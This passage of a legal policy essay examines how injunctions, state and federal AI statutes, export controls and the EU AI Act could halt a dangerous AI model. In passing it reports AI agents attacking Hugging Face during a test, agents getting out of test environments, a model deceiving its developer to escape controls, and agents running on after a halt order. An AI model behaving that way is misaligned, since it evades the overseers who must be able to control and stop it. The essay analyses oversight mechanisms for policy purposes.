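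Anthropic's June withdrawal ended once a new filter blocked the bypass. A judge could set a similarly simple condition by ordering a developer not to offer a hosted model until a named method of bypassing its safeguards no longer works. Both sides could test that in an afternoon, but passing the test would show only that the developer had blocked that one method. The condition would be useless for a model whose weights have been published.

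An order to give notice would burden the developer least. If the company had to give the scientists its risk assessments and 30 days' notice before publishing any weights, it would lose almost no sales, so the judge could set a very small bond. The company would have only a weak prior restraint argument, because it could still publish whatever it liked. The scientists would still need a legal claim and some evidence of likely harm, but they would no longer have to guess when to sue, and they would have the kind of documents that the Amchitka plaintiffs got too late.

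## Would new statutes make it easier to stop a model?

Even an order that only requires notice must be based on a legal wrong, and the scientists have trouble finding one. A legislature could solve that problem by making it illegal to release a model that is too dangerous. It could also change what a plaintiff has to prove before a judge will enforce the law, or let officials stop a model without asking a judge.

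### A fish, a bombing range and a coffee chain

The Supreme Court had to decide whether to stop the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal agency, from finishing a dam on the Little Tennessee River. The dam was nearly complete, but it would destroy the only known habitat of the snail darter, a three-inch fish. The Endangered Species Act requires federal agencies to make sure that their projects don't jeopardise an endangered species, and it lets "any person" sue for an injunction. The trial judge found that stopping the dam would waste about $53 million and refused to grant an injunction.

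In *TVA v. Hill* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the Tellico Dam project had to stop because it threatened an endangered fish, the snail darter. The Court didn't weigh the fish against the money that would be lost, because Congress had already given endangered species "the highest of priorities". A similar law on AI could prevent a developer from citing lost revenue or a race with China to avoid an injunction.

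But nobody in *Hill* disputed that the dam would wipe out the fish, whereas a developer would dispute almost everything about a feared attack. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, held in *Cottonwood Environmental Law Center v. U.S. Forest Service* (2015) that plaintiffs suing under the Endangered Species Act must still prove irreparable harm. On that reading, even a very strict statute removes only the court's weighing of hardships and the public interest. Soon after *Hill*, Tennessee's lawmakers got Congress to exempt the dam, according to EBSCO's *U.S. Supreme Court Protects the Snail Darter*.

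A different environmental law left the judge much more freedom in *Weinberger v. Romero-Barcelo* (1982). Navy pilots training at Vieques, an island off Puerto Rico, sometimes missed their targets and bombed the sea. The Navy didn't have the pollution permit it needed to drop munitions in the water. The trial judge told it to apply for one but let the bombing continue, because the bombs hadn't harmed the water and a halt would hurt national defence. The U.S. Supreme Court approved, saying that a judge is not "mechanically obligated" to forbid every violation. It thought the law's purpose was clean water, which the judge could protect without a halt, and the law also provided for fines and criminal penalties.

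An AI law that merely required a licence could have the same weakness. A developer that released a model without one might pay a fine and keep the model online while it applied. The Navy applied for its permit in December 1979, and 18 months later Puerto Rico denied it a certificate it needed. If a developer published a model's weights during such a wait, refusing the licence afterwards would achieve little.

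*Starbucks v. McKinney* (2024), which held the National Labor Relations Board to *Winter*'s four factors, concerned a statute with vaguer wording. Starbucks had fired seven workers in Memphis who were trying to form a union, and the Board asked for a preliminary injunction to give them their jobs back while it considered the case. The statute lets a judge grant an order that is "just and proper", and the lower courts read that to require only reasonable cause to believe the employer had broken the law. Mann's *Justices side with Starbucks in union organizing dispute* reports that Justice Clarence Thomas replied that the phrase invokes a judge's ordinary discretion.

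The Court also refused to defer to the Board's early view of the facts. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson dissented on that point, noting that the Board had received nearly 20,000 charges in 2023 and authorised only 14 requests for injunctions, so it had already screened out the weak charges. An AI agency that had spent months testing a model would make the same argument for deference, but under *Starbucks* the argument would fail unless Congress had told judges to defer.

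The test may matter less than this suggests. A *Harvard Law Review* comment, *Starbucks Corp. v. McKinney ex rel. NLRB* (2024), cites research finding that, before the ruling, courts using the lenient test refused nearly half of the Board's requests, while courts using the four factors refused about 30%. The Board may have brought weaker cases where it expected to win easily, but the lenient test didn't guarantee an order.

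Congress can set its own test for preliminary injunctions if it does so explicitly. Skadden's *NLRB Must Satisfy Traditional Preliminary Injunction Standard* (2024) notes that some statutes raise the plaintiff's burden or specify how much weight judges should give a factor. The Federal Trade Commission Act lowers the burden by having judges weigh the equities and the commission's chance of winning. Courts have generally read this to mean the commission needn't prove irreparable harm. An AI statute could use the same language.

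### What California nearly passed

The California Legislature passed *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), which would have given the state a strong claim against the release of a dangerous model. The bill would have barred developers from releasing a covered model if there was "an unreasonable risk" that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. It would have let the state's attorney general sue for an injunction, but it didn't give private groups that right.

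The bill didn't mention irreparable harm. Its heaviest fines applied only to violations that caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety, but its injunction clause had no such condition. A California judge would therefore probably have applied the presumption from *IT Corp. v. County of Imperial*, which favours government plaintiffs.

The parties would have mostly disputed whether the risk was unreasonable, and that focus would have helped the state a great deal. A 0.1% chance of an attack that kills 100,000 people would not meet the *Winter* standard, but a judge could easily call that risk unreasonable, especially if a short delay would reduce it.

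The attorney general would also have had better evidence than the scientists have. The bill required developers to record their safety tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, show the attorney general their full safety plans on request, and report safety incidents within 72 hours. Unlike the Amchitka groups, California's attorney general could have seen a developer's internal documents long before the event.

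The bill excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find in sources other than a covered model. A developer therefore couldn't have used this exclusion just because a rival had already published the weights of an equally dangerous covered model. This would have made it harder for developers to justify a series of slightly more dangerous releases by citing one another.

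The bill would have done less about training. Its ban on unreasonable risk didn't apply to training or "reasonable evaluation", so OpenAI might have argued that the ban didn't cover the test in which its agents attacked Hugging Face. But before training began, a developer would have needed a written safety plan and the ability to shut everything down promptly. The attorney general could have asked a court to stop a training run that lacked either. Companies that rent out large computing clusters would also have needed the ability to shut down a customer's training run.

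Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, partly because it covered only the largest and most expensive models. The bill applied to a newly trained model only if it used more than 10^26 computing operations, at a cost of over $100 million, though state officials could have revised the computing threshold in 2027. Newsom's objection looks stronger now, because most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations, according to Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Anthropic, December 2026).

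### What the states did pass

California's next attempt, *SB 53*, has been in force since January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents. The attorney general can sue for a civil penalty under the law but has no power under it to halt a model, and irreparable harm isn't at issue in a suit for a penalty.

The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and let the attorney general seek an injunction. In March 2026 the state replaced it with a law much closer to California's. The new version takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) puts the maximum fine for a first violation at $1 million, which a company with tens of billions in revenue could treat as a cost of doing business.

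Perez points out a gap in both laws. A developer has 24 hours to tell an authority about an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, but neither law says what the authority should do next. A state official could learn that a model has deceived its developer to escape its controls, and have no power under the state's law to stop it.

These laws could still help someone who sues on other grounds. SB 53 penalises a developer that breaks its own published framework. If a developer promises in its framework to withhold a model that reaches some level of danger and releases it anyway, a plaintiff could argue that the release is an "unlawful" business practice under California law.

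Proving the breach could be difficult. In its framework, OpenAI promises to "halt further development" of a model that reaches its Critical threshold until the company has specified strong enough safeguards. Perez reports that in August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, a model it was developing, had reached that threshold for hacking. It paused the work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security controls, but kept developing the model. The company could argue that failing to rule out that Astra had reached the threshold is different from finding that it had. A developer could also avoid a breach by promising less in its next framework.

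Illinois went further with SB 315, which will require annual independent audits of large developers from 2028. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) calls it the first state law to do so. An audit showing that a developer had ignored its own safety rules would be useful evidence for a plaintiff, but a yearly audit might come months after a release. The audit requirement also doesn't authorise anyone to halt a model. Perez describes American state AI laws in general as imposing duties to report, assess or disclose, without a power to interrupt a system.

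The easiest injunction to get under SB 53 protects employees. If a developer punishes a worker for warning about a catastrophic risk, the worker can get a preliminary order by showing "reasonable cause". The Supreme Court refused to read nearly the same test into the labour statute, but California's legislature wrote this one into SB 53, so judges have to use it. The legislature could have set the same test for orders against a dangerous model.

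### Proposals in Washington

Anthropic has supported giving the government power to stop models, but its proposals differ in how easily officials could use that power. Amodei argued in a June 2026 essay that the transparency rules and export controls safety advocates had sought so far were "not enough". Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that he wanted mandatory tests for risks in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. Under the framework Anthropic published with the essay, the government could block or reverse the deployment of a model that failed. OpenAI had proposed an evaluator eight days earlier, but the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that this evaluator could not block a deployment.

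In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under the draft, the government could block a model only by showing a court an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026). The draft would supply the missing legal wrong, at least when the government sues. But the scientists could not use it, and its standard might be harder to meet than *Winter*'s.

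The word "imminent" in the draft creates a difficulty. Suppose a developer plans to publish weights tomorrow, and an attack could come at any time in the next five years. The loss of control over the weights is imminent, but the attack may not be. The government could argue under *Winter* that a later judgment would come too late to prevent the attack, but under the draft the developer could answer that no catastrophe is imminent. A drafter could avoid this by having the court ask whether its last chance to prevent the harm is imminent.

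The draft would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic called the wording "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it. If the final version displaced state nuisance and consumer claims, it could end Florida's lawsuit, even though the law is meant to make dangerous models easier to stop.

Amodei's November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlines legislation that would let the government block risky training as well as releases. The power to block training would be valuable because no existing law clearly makes it unlawful to train a dangerous model. A bill based on the essay would need to specify how much evidence the government must have about a model that doesn't exist yet before blocking its training.

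Two members of the House introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July. Perez explains that it would require large developers to be able to stop a model from running, cut off access and shut a system down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order these measures without a court finding of irreparable harm, but only after a defined incident had occurred. Such an order would be useful against a hosted model whose agents were breaking into computers, but it would come too late to prevent the first incident or to recall published weights.

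The broadest proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, which has not become law. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (November 2026).

A flat ban is the kind of statute the Court enforced in *Hill*. The government would have to show that a system has a forbidden trait, and a court might then refuse to weigh the benefits of keeping the system. But if the law also provided criminal penalties, the developer would cite *Romero-Barcelo*, because the penalties would be another way to make it comply. Much would also depend on how precisely the law defined a precursor, because a judge would be reluctant to punish a company for contempt under a vague definition.

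| Law or proposal | Who could stop a model | On what showing | Must they prove irreparable harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | California's attorney general, through a court | Unreasonable risk of critical harm | Probably not, because of the state's presumption |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Nobody, as the penalty is a fine | None | The question doesn't arise |
| AI Kill Switch Act (not enacted) | Secretary of Homeland Security | A defined incident has occurred | No |
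| Anthropic's October draft | Federal government, through a court | Imminent catastrophic risk | Perhaps not separately, but the showing is at least as demanding |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (not enacted) | Presumably the federal government | The system is superintelligent or has a listed trait | Perhaps not, if courts follow *Hill* |

### Stopping a model without a judge

The US government has already stopped a frontier model without any of these laws. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Perez explains that it was the same model as Claude Mythos 5, but with filters that sent requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to a weaker model, and that Mythos 5 went only to a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure companies. Three days later the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, including Anthropic's own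 employees, from both models. Anthropic reportedly had 90 minutes to take Fable 5 down, and it withdrew both models from everyone.

The order was an export-control directive, a tool for restricting foreign access to sensitive technology. The government never published the directive or stated its legal basis, and it didn't have to show a judge that harm was likely, irreparable or even possible. Anthropic objected to the directive but accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Access returned in stages, ending with Fable 5's worldwide return on 1 July.

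The episode shows that a developer can switch off a hosted model within hours when it has to. It is a poor template for stopping AI in general, because export controls govern who gets a technology rather than whether it is safe. If Anthropic had been able to sort its users by nationality, the directive would not have stopped an American terrorist from using the model. A week before the directive, the President had signed an executive order that said it did not authorise mandatory government approval of new models.

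The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission a more explicit power. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to make the provider of a general-purpose model restrict its availability, withdraw it or recall it. The Commission can do this where "necessary and appropriate", so it doesn't need to persuade a judge first. A company that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

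This reverses the burden that the scientists face in an American court. A developer that wanted to keep selling its model during a challenge would have to ask an EU court to suspend the Commission's decision, and would have to show that it faced serious and irreparable harm. A company that seeks a preliminary injunction against a government order in the United States bears the same burden, as xAI did in Minnesota.

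The EU power covers only a model's presence on the European market, so a developer could keep offering the model elsewhere. A recall would do little about weights that people had already downloaded. The law may not cover internal tests at all. The Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic about agents that got out of test environments, but some lawyers think a research exemption protects such testing, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (October 2026).

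Few other governments have written anything comparable. Perez surveyed forty AI laws, standards and corporate policies and found a binding requirement to stop something in only seven: the EU's act, two Chinese measures, two Korean laws, a Vietnamese law and California's AI Transparency Act. The Californian act makes a provider revoke a licence if the licensee disables the labels on AI-generated content, which is unrelated to catastrophe. The Chinese measures let officials suspend services, mostly to control information. In Korea, the head of any central government agency can demand an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to life, though disagreement between agencies could weaken this power. Only the EU's power to restrict, withdraw or recall applies directly to a general-purpose model.

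The figure of seven out of forty makes the law look slightly weaker than it is, because thirteen of the forty are American state laws on companion chatbots and five are voluntary industry commitments, which bind no one. The count also leaves out general powers such as injunctions and export controls. Still, Perez's finding that no American AI law lets officials halt a running model is hard to dispute.

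Legal authority would not always be enough to stop a model. In Perez's study of AI incidents, nobody stopped the system in 632 cases where it was possible to do so, and in 506 of them legal authority was missing. That supports new legislation, but many of those cases involved harms such as deepfakes, which Perez chose to classify as legal gaps. With AI agents the obstacle was usually technical, so even if Congress gave an official the power to order a halt, the agents might keep running on another server.

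### Should courts or officials decide?

Officials with emergency powers can act faster than judges. After a second Boeing 737 MAX crashed in March 2019, the Federal Aviation Administration grounded the aircraft within three days, before investigators had established the cause. The restraining order in *Doe v. OpenAI* took four days and covered one user's account, and the ruling on the song lyrics took 16 months. But an agency that has to hold a full hearing can be slower than a court. In 2021, cases at the National Labor Relations Board took an average of 286 days to go from a complaint to an administrative judge's decision or a settlement, and the Board took another 305 days to issue its order. The Board asks courts for injunctions because its own process is slow.

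An agency can also hire people who understand the technology and give them a continuing right to inspect it, whereas a judge depends on what the two sides submit, often within a few weeks. This is a strong argument for an agency, but it is still largely hypothetical in the United States, where the government tests frontier models under voluntary agreements. Perez finds that most AI laws leave the developer to judge whether its own system has crossed a danger threshold. An agency that receives only the developer's account would know little more than a court.

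Expert agencies make mistakes too. The Federal Aviation Administration was the last major aviation regulator to ground the 737 MAX, two days after China's. If a future AI agency decided that a model was safe enough, the scientists could probably do nothing about it, because courts presume they can't review an agency's decision not to enforce the law. The scientists can at least start a lawsuit without an official's permission.

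The bigger worry is that officials who can switch off a model within 90 minutes could do so because they dislike the company, rather than because the model is dangerous. A judge has to hear both sides and give reasons that a higher court can check. The government published no reasons for the June directive, and if it rested on the main export-control statute, Anthropic would have had trouble challenging it, because that statute exempts such decisions from the usual form of judicial review. A few months earlier, the government had punished Anthropic in their dispute over the Pentagon's use of Claude, and courts have disagreed about whether those measures were lawful.

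Courts can restrain such powers when the law lets them review the decision. The judge who blocked the 2010 drilling moratorium criticised it as a "blanket moratorium, with no parameters", because the Interior Department had assumed that every deepwater rig was as dangerous as the one that exploded. An official who halted all AI training after one company's accident would risk the same criticism. But requiring the official to prove that each model is dangerous would slow the official down, and a developer can publish a model's weights in an afternoon.

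American workplace-safety law offers a compromise. Under a 1970 statute, the Secretary of Labor can ask a federal judge to stop work if a danger could reasonably be expected to cause death or serious injury immediately, or before ordinary enforcement could remove it. The judge can issue the order without notifying the employer, but it then lasts no more than five days. If the Secretary arbitrarily refuses to ask for an order, a worker who might be hurt can sue to make the Secretary ask.

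An AI law like this would give the government a legal claim. It would also give the judge a test that suits published weights, because ordinary enforcement can't remove the danger once people have copies. "Could reasonably be expected" also seems easier to prove than "likely". Five days would be enough to keep the weights private until both sides could argue. The scientists could take their test results to the agency, and if it ignored them, they could sue, provided Congress gave them the same right that workers have. They would still have to show that the agency's refusal was arbitrary, which is difficult when experts disagree about the danger.
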